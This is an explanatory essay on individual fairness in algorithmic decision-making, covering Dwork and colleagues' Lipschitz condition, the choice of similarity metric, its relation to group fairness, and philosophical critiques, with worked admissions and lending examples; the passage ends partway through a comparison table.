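# Individual fairness and the problem of choosing a similarity metric

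## The rule that similar people be treated similarly

Individual fairness requires a system that makes decisions about people to treat any two of them no more differently than they differ in ways relevant to the decision. Such systems screen job applicants, set loan terms or advise universities on admissions. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long known this principle as the demand to treat like cases alike, and associate it with Aristotle. In 2011 a group of computer scientists expressed it mathematically, so that one can check whether a working system satisfies it.

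Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wrote *Fairness Through Awareness* with a particular case in mind, a tracking network that the Wall Street Journal had reported on in 2010. The network followed people's browsing, shopping and location and sorted each person into one of 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The credit card company Capital One used the groups to decide which cards to show visitors to its site. This raised the worry of steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers, which outsiders could not easily detect.

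### The condition

Let V be the set of people the system decides about, and A the set of outcomes it can give them. In the simplest case, A has two members, such as "admit" and "reject". A decision rule M takes a person x and returns M(x), which gives a probability for each outcome. The system draws the outcome at random with those probabilities.

The setting also needs two distances. The similarity metric d gives each pair of people a number, d(x, y), for how different they are with respect to the task, where 0 means no relevant difference. The outcome distance D gives a number for how far apart two sets of probabilities lie, and so for how differently the rule treats two people. Individual fairness requires that for every pair x and y in V,

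D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Some later versions multiply d by a constant L, which converts the scale used for differences between people into the scale used for differences between their outcomes. In the original, L is 1, so whoever builds d has to get the scale right.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives a numerical example. College applicants x and y have similar grades and test scores and come from the same high school, but y's family is less wealthy. Suppose that family wealth should not count in admissions, so the metric gives it no weight and d(x, y) = 0.01. A system trained on past admissions decisions gives x a 0.9 chance of admission and y a 0.7 chance. For D, Fleisher uses total variation distance, the first measure Dwork and colleagues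 introduce, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. Here that is ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2. Since 0.2 is larger than 0.01, the system is unfair to this pair.

The college could repair this by giving the two applicants chances of 0.9 and 0.89, or 0.7 and 0.71, or 0.4 each. The condition limits the gap between their chances, not how high they are. It also depends completely on the metric d. If the metric had included family wealth and put the two applicants 0.25 apart, the original scores would have met the condition.

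The choice of D matters too, though less. Total variation never exceeds 1, so d has to run from near 0 for very similar people to near 1 for very dissimilar ones. Dwork and colleagues thought another measure might work better. For each outcome, divide the larger of the two probabilities by the smaller; D is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. In the admissions case, the ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, for "admit" and 0.3/0.1, or 3, for "reject", so D is log 3, or about 1.1. Applicant y is three times as likely as x to be rejected, which is hard to see from the 20-point gap.

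Each applicant eventually gets a yes or a no, but the rule assigns probabilities because the condition can force a deterministic rule to give everyone the same answer. Suppose 101 applicants are lined up from strongest to weakest, each at distance 0.01 from the next. A deterministic rule that admits the first must also admit the second, because the outcome distance between certain admission and certain rejection is 1, more than the 0.01 between the applicants. The same reasoning applies to each following pair, so the rule must admit everyone. A rule that assigns probabilities can lower the chance of admission from 1 to 0 along the line, one percentage point at a time, without breaking the condition.

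Dwork and colleagues strictly required only that the distance d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 from any person to themselves. Two different people may also be at distance 0. Most later work adds the triangle inequality (the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z). Some of the original proofs already rely on it.

### Why equal rates are not enough

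An alternative to individual fairness is group fairness, which covers any requirement that compares statistics, such as selection rates or error rates, between groups of people. Its simplest form is statistical parity, under which each outcome is equally common in the groups compared. Usually one of these is a protected group, meaning one that the law protects from discrimination or that the system's owner wants to protect, such as a group defined by race or sex.

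Dwork and colleagues saw merit in statistical parity. If it holds, members of the protected group are as likely as anyone else to get any given outcome, and an observer who learns a person's outcome learns nothing about whether that person belongs to the group. But they objected that a system can meet it and still be "blatantly unfair" to particular people, and they gave three cases.

They called the first "reduced utility". Suppose that in the protected group the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. An organisation that wants talented people but knows only the majority's pattern selects those with a background in economics. It can select the same proportion of each group and still pick the wrong people from the protected one. This mistake comes from ignoring group membership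 and doesn't require malice.

In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm maliciously or carelessly selects unqualified members of the protected group, and their poor record later serves as the excuse for turning the group away. Dwork and colleagues report a milder variant in hiring, where some firms under audit make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Fleisher describes the same problem in admissions, where a college vets majority applicants carefully but fills the minority share at random. The admission rates match, but a hard-working minority applicant who loses the draw has a fair complaint. The Lipschitz condition rules out such a draw if the metric puts that applicant close to a majority applicant of equal merit, because the admissions rule must then give the two nearly the same chance.

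Subset targeting exploits the fact that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for parts of the group. An advertiser can show a product to equal shares of both populations while choosing members of the protected group who are likely to want it and outsiders who are not. Anyone who clicks then more or less reveals which group they belong to. Dwork and colleagues also imagine an advertiser who wants to reach people with AIDS, under a rule that enforces parity for people who are HIV-positive. The advertiser can show the advertisement to those with AIDS and leave out other HIV-positive people, while still meeting the required overall rate for the HIV-positive group. They left open whether the Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric would hide such information better.

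A system can satisfy group measures of fairness and still treat similar people differently, even when nobody intends it to. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) shows this with a small invented data set in which three women and three men apply for a job. The metric averages applicants' differences in education and in work experience, each scaled by the largest difference in the data. The system accepts one woman and one man, so statistical parity holds, and it accepts the same share of the qualified candidates in each group. But in one pair with identical education and experience, and so at distance 0, the woman gets a score of 0.9 and the man 0.2. In another identical pair, the man gets 0.7 and the woman 0.4. Because one difference favours a woman and the other a man, they cancel out in the selection rates and can be seen only by comparing pairs.

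The other tempting remedy, deleting race, sex and similar attributes from the data, fails because other data carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues called this remedy "fairness through blindness". They cite an informal study of Facebook users that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so removing the profile field where he states his preference hides very little. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, uses address in place of race. Blindness also doesn't help in the case of the talented engineers, where the organisation went wrong because it ignored group membership.

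The "awareness" in the 2011 paper's title refers to the metric, which may take protected attributes into account. It can therefore treat a top engineering student from one group as the counterpart of a top finance student from the other. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the Lipschitz condition as one of the most widely adopted definitions of individual fairness, but bases similarity only on non-sensitive features. Under that version, the two students remain far apart and the reduced-utility problem returns.

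### Small changes in a person, small changes in the decision

The inequality compares two people, but it can also be read as a limit on how much one person's prediction changes when that person is altered. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proves that the two readings are equivalent. Suppose people are altered so that nobody moves further than some distance ρ, as measured by d. If a rule satisfies the condition with constant L, nobody's prediction changes by more than Lρ, because each altered person is within ρ of the original. Conversely, suppose this bound holds for every ρ and every such alteration. For any two people x and y, let ρ be the distance between them, and consider the alteration that turns x into y and leaves everyone else alone. The bound for this alteration is the Lipschitz condition for x and y.

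Individual fairness is a robustness requirement that allows small relevant changes in a person to cause only small changes in the decision. In Fleisher's example, making an applicant's family poorer moves the applicant by 0.01 under the similarity metric. This should change the chance of admission by at most one percentage point, but the chance changes by twenty.

Social scientists have long run this kind of test by hand in correspondence studies, where an investigator replaces the names of white applicants on résumés with names more common among African Americans and sees whether the employer's response gets worse. In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) start from this example and treat individual fairness as robustness to such edits, which lets them use training methods from research on adversarial attacks. They prefer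 to call a close pair "comparable" rather than similar, since the two people may differ in a sensitive attribute such as race. Fleisher objects that a system which must never react to a protected attribute has again given up awareness of it. That seems right about their method, but the fault lies in the choice of the metric d, since a metric that takes race or sex into account also yields a robustness requirement.

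Conditions of the same form appear elsewhere in computer science. Dwork and colleagues noted that theirs generalises differential privacy, a guarantee that the answer to a database query will hardly depend on any one record. In differential privacy, databases take the place of people, and the distance between two databases is proportional to the number of records in which they differ. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) uses one definition for individual fairness and two kinds of robustness in image classifiers, requiring that inputs within a set distance of each other have outputs within a set distance too. This is coarser than the Lipschitz condition because it requires nothing of a pair just beyond the threshold. The meaning of "close" varies with the property being tested. Two images are close for adversarial robustness if their pixels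 nearly match, and for semantic robustness if they show similar things. Two people are close for individual fairness if they have similar features.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. With images, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the change can be so small that people still recognise the original class while the model does not. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, point out that such attacks have the form of individual fairness violations, since a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. But for adversarial examples, closeness means that the change is too small to alter what the input is, and people can check whether that is true.

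Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) checked a distance metric for handwritten digits against human judgment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They changed 20 pixels of a 3 so that people read it as a 5, but robust models still classified it as a 3. One model was proven to be 87% accurate on the test images under any change up to a certain size. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that size, the model agreed with human labellers 12% of the time. Asking people which digit they saw was enough to show that the metric was wrong.

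Nobody can check an admissions metric by looking at two applicants and seeing whether family wealth should separate them. An obvious difference, such as a different name, sex or neighbourhood, may be one that should not matter, while a single lapsed licence may rightly decide whether someone gets a job as a driver. *fAux* (2022), a paper on testing models for individual fairness, distinguishes adversarial tests, which look for weakness to anomalous inputs, from fairness tests, which look for sensitivity to protected attributes. The deeper difference is that closeness between people is a judgement about what should matter. Yeom and Fredrikson call the question of who counts as similar a difficult societal one.

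### Who sets the metric

Dwork and colleagues held that the metric should ideally express ground truth about how similar people are for the task. Where ground truth is unavailable, they allowed the metric to express the best approximation on which society can agree. Discovering a fact is rather different from reaching an agreement, and the paper moves quickly from one to the other. Citing the political philosopher John Rawls, Dwork and colleagues assumed that the metric would be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They expected that a regulator would typically impose it from outside, or that a civil rights organisation would propose it.

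In "Fairness Through Awareness", the metric comes from outside because the vendor, the party that wants people classified, is not trusted to choose it. A trusted data owner holds the personal data and does the classifying. The vendor only specifies a loss for each outcome for each person, and the data owner looks for the rule with the lowest loss that still treats similar people similarly. This leaves the vendor a good deal of freedom. Two advertisers using the same metric of creditworthiness can both comply even if one seeks people with good credit and the other seeks people with poor credit.

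Dwork and colleagues also argued that such metrics were already in use, mostly out of public view. Lenders rely on credit scores, colleges combine grades with test results, and advertisers assume that people who buy one thing in one postcode resemble people who buy another thing elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues wanted these metrics made public. They also allowed for deliberate adjustments, such as the points some admissions offices add to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Their mathematics, they noted, works whether or not the metric is correct, so a system can satisfy the condition perfectly under a metric that nobody should accept.

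Dwork and colleagues called justifying the claim that a metric is available "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework", and it remains a challenge. According to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026), task-specific metrics are rarely available in practice, and auditors commonly compare each person with their neighbours in the data instead. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) treats the principle as usable only once someone has specified a meaningful basis for comparison, and Makhlouf and colleagues advise against using the principle in any field that lacks a trustworthy metric. In a later talk, described in Northeastern University's *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, Dwork gave as a reason for the difficulty that the metric would have to come from a system that is already fair, and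 such a system does not always exist.

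## What a chosen metric requires and what it permits

The metric d excludes some decision rules, and the decider chooses among those that remain. At least one always remains, because a rule that gives everyone the same probabilities satisfies the condition whatever d is.

### Finding the cheapest rule

L(x, a) is the loss that the decider assigns to giving person x outcome a. Dwork and colleagues show that finding the rule that meets the condition with the least average loss is a linear program, because the average loss and the constraints are sums of unknown probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. With two outcomes and total variation as D, each pair of people x and y adds two inequalities, because neither person's chance of acceptance may exceed the other's by more than d(x, y). A thousand applicants give 999,000 inequalities.

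For example, suppose a decider wants to accept applicant x and reject applicants y and z, and loses 1 for each person who gets the wrong outcome. If their chances of acceptance are p_x, p_y and p_z, the total expected loss is (1 − p_x) + p_y + p_z. A decider with no constraints could reduce this to 0. Suppose also that the distances between the applicants are d(x, y) = 0.1, d(y, z) = 0.3 and d(x, z) = 0.4.

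Accepting x with a chance of 0.1 and rejecting the other two results in a loss of 0.9. Raising x's chance further doesn't reduce the loss, because y's chance must stay within 0.1 of x's and so rises by the same amount. Once x's chance passes 0.4, z's must rise too, and the loss grows. The least loss is therefore 0.9, only slightly below the loss of 1 from rejecting everyone. Several rules achieve it. Chances of 0.1, 0 and 0 give the decider the same loss as chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, but y has no chance under the first rule and a 30% chance under the second.

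If d(x, y) rises to 0.5 and the other distances stay the same, the decider can give x a chance of 0.4 and reject y and z outright. This reduces the loss by a third, to 0.6. The distance between x and z is now the binding limit, so raising d(x, y) further would not reduce the loss.

The program covers only the people in V. If the decider has data on only a sample, someone has to extend the rule to everyone else, which Dwork and colleagues note as an additional challenge.

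### Why the scale matters

Multiplying all three original distances by ten keeps the order of similarity the same, with x and y still the closest pair, but d(x, y) becomes 1, so the decider can accept x and reject the others at no loss. Halving the original distances instead raises the minimum loss to 0.95. People can therefore agree completely about who is more similar to whom and still disagree about what the condition requires.

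The right scale also depends on the choice of outcome distance. Total variation gives the same distance between chances of 0.50 and 0.51 as between chances of 0.01 and 0.02, while the ratio-based measure gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second. For rare outcomes, such as a scarce scholarship, the ratio-based measure seems closer to what people would complain about.

Under total variation, a distance of 1 or more places no constraint on how a rule treats a pair. Under the ratio-based measure, the condition becomes p_x ≤ e^(d(x,y)) · p_y. The same inequality must hold for the chances of rejection, and with x and y exchanged. A distance of 0.1 lets the chances differ by a factor of up to about 1.1, and a distance of 3 by a factor of up to about 20. But no finite distance lets a rule reject one person with certainty while giving another any chance of acceptance.

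This changes the three-applicant case a good deal. With the original distances and the ratio-based measure, y's chance must be at least 0.90 times x's, and z's at least 0.67 times x's. Each point of acceptance for x then requires more than a point and a half for y and z combined, so rejecting all three minimizes the decider's loss. Dwork and colleagues prove that total variation never exceeds the ratio-based measure, so the ratio-based condition is stricter for any given d. A regulator who sets distances for one measure can't assume they will suit a decider who uses the other.

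The ratio-based measure is also the one that yields differential privacy as a special case. Differential privacy multiplies the number of differing records by a single constant, ε, which sets how strict the guarantee is. In the original form of individual fairness, strictness depends instead on the scale of d.

Dwork and colleagues borrowed a faster method than the linear program from that field. The method replaces each person with a stand-in drawn at random from the population, with nearby people exponentially more likely to be drawn. The loss is the distance between the person and the stand-in. How well this works depends on the metric's doubling dimension, the smallest k such that any ball can be covered by 2^k balls of half its radius. If k is bounded and people are not packed too closely, the average loss is bounded too. But for some metrics of dimension around k, every rule that satisfies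 the ratio-based condition has an average loss at least proportional to k. The decider may therefore have to be imprecise when the metric allows people to differ in many independent ways.

### How far apart two groups can end up

By limiting how differently a rule can treat any two people, the condition also limits how far apart the average chances of acceptance can be for two groups, S and T. Dwork and colleagues found that, for total variation, the largest possible gap equals the Earthmover distance between the groups, provided that d obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1. The Earthmover distance is the least average distance, as measured by d, that members of S would have to move for their distribution to match that of T.

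To see why the gap cannot be larger, we can pair each member of S with a member of T, splitting people into fractions if the groups differ in size. Within each pair, the two chances differ by at most the distance between the two people. The gap between the group averages is the average of the differences within pairs, so it is at most the average distance within pairs. This holds for every pairing, so the gap is at most the smallest average distance that any pairing gives, which is the Earthmover distance.

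We still have to show that some rule reaches this limit. Finding the rule with the largest gap is a linear program, and every linear program with an optimal solution has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. If we leave out the requirement that no chance exceeds 1, the dual is the problem of moving S onto T at the least total distance. The dual allows people to travel through intermediate stops, but by the triangle inequality a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the optimal value is the Earthmover distance. Restoring the requirement doesn't change this value, because we can shift all the chances by the same amount so that the lowest is 0, and since no two people are more than 1 apart, no chance is then above 1.

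For the ratio-based measure, the Earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap, but Dwork and colleagues left an exact formula as an open question.

The main example concerns loan advertisements. In a population of 1,000, S has 100 members and T has 900. The metric, based on something like credit scores, sorts people into a low-credit and a high-credit cluster. The low-credit cluster contains 90 members of S, which is 90% of the group, and 90 members of T, which is 10%. If the distance is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters, the Earthmover distance between S and T is 0.8, because 80% of S would have to move from the low-credit cluster to the high-credit one to match the distribution of T. A rule that shows the better loan to everyone in the high-credit cluster and to nobody else produces an 80-point gap, since 90% of T and 10% of S see the better loan, yet no pair of people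 violates the condition. If the clusters were 0.25 apart, the gap could be at most 20 points.

Dwork and colleagues point out that a vendor hostile to S can exploit this. The vendor replaces the ordinary offer to the low-credit cluster with an advertisement designed to drive people away. This loses 90% of the customers in S and only 10% of those in T, while still treating similar people alike.

The theorem gives the worst gap that the condition allows, though a particular rule may have a much smaller one. A regulator can calculate this worst case from the metric and the population before anyone has built a decision rule. If the Earthmover distance is small, every compliant rule will come close to statistical parity.

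### Closing the gap

Suppose the regulator wants parity in the loan case as well. Within each credit cluster, everyone must have the same chance of seeing the better loan. Because S is mostly in one cluster and T mostly in the other, the group averages can match only if that chance is the same in both clusters. Everyone is then treated the same, regardless of the vendor's aims.

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy they call "fair affirmative action", which requires parity and drops the Lipschitz condition between members of S and members of T, but keeps it within each group. The first step assigns each member of S a set of stand-ins in T, with a probability for each. This assignment makes the total distance between people and their stand-ins as small as possible, while spreading S as a whole evenly over T and giving similar members of S similar stand-ins. The second step solves the ordinary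 linear program for T alone, using a loss that also counts what the vendor would gain or lose on the members of S whom each member of T represents. Each member of S then receives the average treatment of their stand-ins.

In the loan case, the 10 high-credit members of S get high-credit stand-ins. Each of the 90 low-credit members gets a high-credit stand-in with probability 8/9 and a low-credit one with probability 1/9. If the vendor shows the better loan only to high-credit members of T, a low-credit member of S has an 8/9 chance of seeing it, while a low-credit member of T, at distance 0, never does. The low-credit members of T have the strongest complaint. Dwork and colleagues prove that the worst such violation for each member of S, averaged over S, is at most the average distance between members of S and their stand-ins. In this case both averages are 0.8.

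A simpler approach would be to drop the condition between the groups and enforce parity without matching, but that would allow the self-fulfilling prophecy. The matching guards against it by keeping each member of S as close as possible to comparable people in T.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest replacing the metric d with a new metric d′ that stays as close as possible to d but makes the Earthmover distance between S and T small. One reason to do this is the view that d misses potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources, so that the strongest members of S belong beside the strongest members of T. Apart from some rescaling, only the distances between the groups need to change. The mathematics does not determine when such an adjustment is morally justified.

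Adjusting the metric removes the formal violations, but the same people may still lose out. Suppose the adjusted metric d′ places low-credit members of S at distance 0 from high-credit members of T, and the two clusters within T stay 1 apart. By the triangle inequality, the low-credit members of S are then at least 1 away from the low-credit members of T. These two low-credit groups were at distance 0 under the original metric d, but under d′ their members can no longer cite each other's treatment as evidence of unfairness.

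Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, examined when a rule can satisfy both parity and individual fairness without losing more accuracy than parity alone requires. The accuracy condition excludes constant rules, which satisfy both but are useless. In their example, a college predicts the grades of male and female applicants, and the most accurate way to reach parity is to average the two groups' predictions at each percentile, so that the median man and the median woman get the same score.

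Suppose women's predicted grades are 0.4 above men's at every percentile, with medians of 3.2 and 2.8. Adjusting the predictions to achieve parity moves both medians to 3.0. But if a man and a woman both had original predictions of 3.2, he now gets 3.4 and she gets 3.0. If the original prediction measures similarity, these two people are at distance 0 but end up 0.4 apart. No constant L permits this gap, because L times 0 is 0. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under mild assumptions, this conflict arises whenever the original predictions do not already satisfy parity, and that it also arises for every optimal compromise that moves only part of the way towards parity. Adding random noise with a mean of zero doesn't remove the conflict.

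A looser condition, which requires only that people closer than ε get scores closer than δ, leaves more room to move toward parity. In the example, full parity shifts each person's score by 0.2, and it can shift two nearby people's scores in opposite directions, so it is sure to meet the condition if δ is at least ε + 0.4. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the college can go half of the way to parity, shrinking the gap between men and women from 0.4 to 0.2.

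The impossibility result depends on a metric that ignores sex, even though the decision rule may use sex. If the metric compared applicants by their percentile within their own sex, the averaged predictions could comply. Xu and Strohmer describe the conflict as between two kinds of similarity, a person's position in their own group and their position in the whole population. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) discusses a similar dispute in which a rejected male job applicant points to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews, and argues that such cases do not reveal two competing kinds of fairness. That seems right for this theorem at least. Whether the man has a good complaint depends on whether the same qualifications mean the same thing for men and women, and anyone who chooses d has already taken a position on that.

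### Unfair rules that pass

The condition limits differences in treatment, so a rule that treats everyone badly can satisfy it. Fleisher gives two cases. In Universal Rejection, a system that advises on college admissions recommends rejecting every applicant. In High Risk, a system that scores people's risk of reoffending satisfies the condition, and then its makers raise everyone's score by the same significant amount. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the system still satisfies the condition. But the capable applicants and the people with inflated risk scores can object that nobody has justified their treatment.

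Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, replies that such rules need not discriminate, since they don't disadvantage any particular group, and that rejecting everyone greatly harms a decider who needs to accept someone. He then constructs rules that harm the decider less and are more targeted, by starting from scores that satisfy the condition and altering them without increasing the distance between any two of them.

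One of these alterations folds part of the scale over. If job applicants have scores between 0 and 1, for example, it could reverse the scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so that 0.5 stays where it is and 0.6 becomes 0.4, and lower every score above 0.6 by 0.2. No two people are further apart than before, so the condition still holds. But an applicant who had 0.6 now ranks below one who had 0.5. If many members of one group have scores in that range, and the groups are alike above it, the fold lowers that group's average more than the other's. It can also put weaker members of the group ahead of stronger ones, which brings back the self-fulfilling prophecy that individual fairness was supposed to prevent.

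A less conspicuous alteration gives everyone who scored between 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.4 and lowers every higher score by 0.1. Someone could do this without bad intent, for instance by sorting scores into risk bands. Räz thinks it may be the more troubling case, because nobody moves ahead of anybody else and a check of the ranking would not detect the change.

The choice of metric can also remove the constraint. Räz considers a data set detailed enough to tell every person apart, for example by DNA, fingerprints or photographs of faces. If d is 0 between a person and themselves and 1 between any two different people, every rule satisfies the condition, because the outcome distance is at most 1. The decider can then treat each person in any way. At the other extreme, if d is 0 between all people, the decider must treat everyone identically.

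A regulator is unlikely to accept a metric under which everyone is maximally different from everyone else. But Räz argues that the problem is one of degree. Each feature that singles people out gives the decision-maker more freedom to treat people differently, and how much depends on the weight the metric gives that feature. Comparing people by their true suitability for a job does not solve the problem either. If the rule requires equal treatment only for people with exactly the same probabilities of being suitable, and the data are detailed, very few people will match.

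### Sharp cut-offs

Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about the legal principle behind individual fairness, that like cases should be treated alike. They formalise the principle and find that it is far from empty. In their view, it settles "far more cases than we would want", often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

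Sharp cut-offs are one example, which Fleisher takes from their earlier work. Suppose people may drive from the age of 17. Someone who turned 17 yesterday may drive and someone who turns 17 tomorrow may not, so the outcome distance between them is 1, although their ages differ by two days. On any metric that changes gradually with age, the distance between them is close to 0, so the law breaks the condition. The same is true of a pass mark, or of the blood pressure above which doctors start treatment.

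Whether the principle is empty or too demanding thus depends on the distances the metric assigns. The condition forbids any sudden jump in treatment if close neighbours link the whole population, as in the line of 101 applicants, but it forbids nothing if everyone is far from everyone else. Lawmakers could make the driving age satisfy the condition by choosing a metric that puts a distance of 1 between people on either side of their 17th birthday. But that metric merely restates the law, so satisfying the condition under it is no evidence that the law is fair.

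Räz notes that a yes-or-no decision based on a threshold can also break the condition, even if the underlying scores satisfy it. Two applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are close, but a bank that lends to everyone above 0.5 gives only one of them a loan. Dwork and colleagues show that further processing of the outcomes cannot break the condition, but their result covers outcomes that the system has drawn at random, not thresholds applied to the scores themselves. A bank that uses the score as the probability of granting the loan keeps the guarantee, but it will sometimes refuse the better of two applicants, which most lenders would probably not want to explain to a customer.

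### Treating different people differently

Aristotle's principle is usually taken to have another half, that unlike cases deserve unlike treatment. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, writes this half as the Inverse Lipschitz Condition: for every pair x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≥ d(x, y).

Eva considers the converse condition, that the distance between two people's outcomes be no smaller than their distance d under the metric, at least as compelling as the original. If women reoffend much less often than men, for example, predicting similar rates for both would be plainly unfair. Together, the two conditions require the outcome distance to equal d, which Eva calls the strong Lipschitz condition.

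The inverse condition rules out Universal Rejection whenever two applicants are a nonzero distance apart. It also rules out the fold and the flattened band if the original scores matched the distances exactly. Applicants with scores of 0.5 and 0.7, for example, were 0.2 apart but have the same score after the fold. In the three-applicant case, the condition also breaks the tie between the rules with the lowest loss. With the original distances, chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 satisfy both conditions, but chances of 0.1, 0 and 0 fail the inverse condition because they treat y and z identically although they are 0.3 apart.

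High Risk still passes, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the gaps between them. A complete reversal also passes, with the best applicant getting the worst applicant's score and so on through the ranking. Distances have no direction, so both conditions can be met even when the better applicant gets the worse chance. A driving age fails both conditions on a metric that changes gradually with age, because it can treat people born two days apart differently and it treats a 20-year-old exactly like a 60-year-old.

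The strong condition can also be impossible to meet. If d(x, y) is raised to 0.5 in the three-applicant case, the distances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The three chances of acceptance are points on a line, and they cannot be exactly these distances apart, because the two shorter distances would have to add up to the longest. With two outcomes and total variation, only a metric that arranges everyone along a single line can satisfy both conditions. If the metric in this setting puts all people at distance 1 from one another, the original condition permits everything, and the inverse one cannot be met for more than two people.

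Eva would rather apply the idea to groups, partly because he thinks that using another algorithm to set d only raises the question of that algorithm's fairness. His "base rate tracking" requires the gap between two groups' average risk scores to equal the gap between their actual rates. This avoids the need for a metric on individuals, but it can't detect a lender swapping the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified member of the same group, because the group's average does not change. The Lipschitz condition with a suitable d would detect the swap, because each of the two now has a score far from those of similar people. Eva answers that other group measures, such as error rates, will detect such swaps if there are many of them.

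### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of individual fairness can accept most of these cases if they treat the Lipschitz condition as necessary for fairness but not sufficient, as Eva does. An unfair rule that satisfies the condition is then not a counterexample. Dwork and colleagues, however, sometimes call the condition a definition of fairness. Fleisher, like Eva, holds that treating similar people similarly is "at best" necessary, and notes that philosophers have long said the same about consistency and justice.

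Someone might instead defend the stronger claim by saying that Universal Rejection is unjust or harmful without being unfair. Fleisher doubts that fairness and justice can be separated so neatly, and thinks a rejected applicant who called the treatment unfair would be using the right word. He adds that a notion of fairness that allowed such decisions would be less useful to people trying to make machine learning more ethical.

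If the condition is only necessary, something else has to exclude the bad rules that satisfy it. In the original framework, the decider's loss function helps do this, since few colleges want to reject everyone, but it is not reliable. With the ratio-based measure in the three-applicant case, rejecting everyone had the lowest loss among the rules the condition allowed, even though the decider wanted to accept x. And a decider who is hostile to a group will have a loss function that reflects that hostility. Räz recommends adding other requirements, such as preserving the order of applicants where order matters, and combining individual with group measures, because each can block some manipulations that the other allows.

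Sharp cut-offs are harder to accommodate. As Eva points out, a necessary condition for fairness is refuted if a fair rule violates it, and a driving age looks like such a rule. A defender could reply that the driving age is slightly unfair to people just below it, but that society accepts this because a fixed age is clear and cheap to enforce. This reply is plausible for driving, where the wait is short, but less plausible for a treatment that a patient needs now.

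## Deciding which differences between people should count

A college can't find out from its applicants' files whether family wealth should affect their chances of admission. When Fleisher put applicants x and y only 0.01 apart, he assumed on moral grounds that wealth should not count, and his conclusion that the college treated y unfairly depends on that assumption.

### What goes into a metric

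Besides choosing the features, whoever builds a metric has to decide how much each one counts and which differences are too small to count at all. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, compares this with weighing. A scientific balance might show that two objects weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces, while a grocer's scale shows a pound for both, and the right scale depends on the purpose. He applies this to a proposal to give graduates two votes. Opponents can accept that intelligence tests reveal large differences between adults, but they think that what matters for voting is the ability to reason at all, so a crude measure is the right one. Their metric would put all adults who can reason at distance 0 from each other, and the supporters' metric would not, although the two sides may agree about every test result.

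The builder may also have to correct what the data record. Suppose two applicants get the same exam score, but one took the exam in a second language. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, suggests in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that a policymaker could regard this applicant as better qualified, because reaching that score despite the language barrier points to more ability or effort. The metric would then place the two applicants some distance apart despite their equal scores.

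Which differences should count depends on what the decision is for. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes three aims that a college might have. It might want the applicants who have achieved the most by the time they apply, or those with the most innate potential, regardless of how their upbringing has affected it. It might also want to act as a social equaliser and admit people from different classes at about the same rate. Two applicants with the same grades, one from an excellent school and one from a poor school, are alike under the first aim but probably not under the second.

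Friedler and colleagues connect these aims to the economist John Roemer, who thought that people should be held responsible for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth or for bad luck. According to Roemer, disagreements about fairness are often about when in a person's life society should equalize opportunities, and from what age people should be held responsible for their choices.

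### Two colleges that use race

Fleisher uses two invented universities to show how much these decisions matter. In Discriminatory Admissions, a university wants students who will graduate, get high grades, add to its reputation and find jobs. It trains a system on its past admissions decisions, which favoured white applicants, and the system learns to prefer a white applicant to a black applicant with the same record. The system predicts success very accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back.

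In Affirmative Action, another university wants diversity as well as successful students. It adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test with a top score of 1600. Its reasons are that the test may be biased and that black applicants typically have less access to test preparation. A system trained on this university's decisions learns to admit more black applicants.

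Both systems use race, and each can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under some metric. Fleisher's metric for Affirmative Action treats a white applicant with a score of 1400 and a black applicant with a score of 1250 as similar. To compare the universities, suppose that a 100-point difference in score equals a distance of 0.1 and that the second university adds exactly 150 points to each black applicant's score. Suppose also that racism at the first university harms a black student's prospects as much as scoring 150 points lower would. If the first university measures similarity by predicted success, it in effect subtracts 150 points from every black applicant's score.

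| Pair of applicants | Distance in Discriminatory Admissions | Distance in Affirmative Action |
|---|---|---|
| White with 1400, black with 1250 | 0.30 | 0 |
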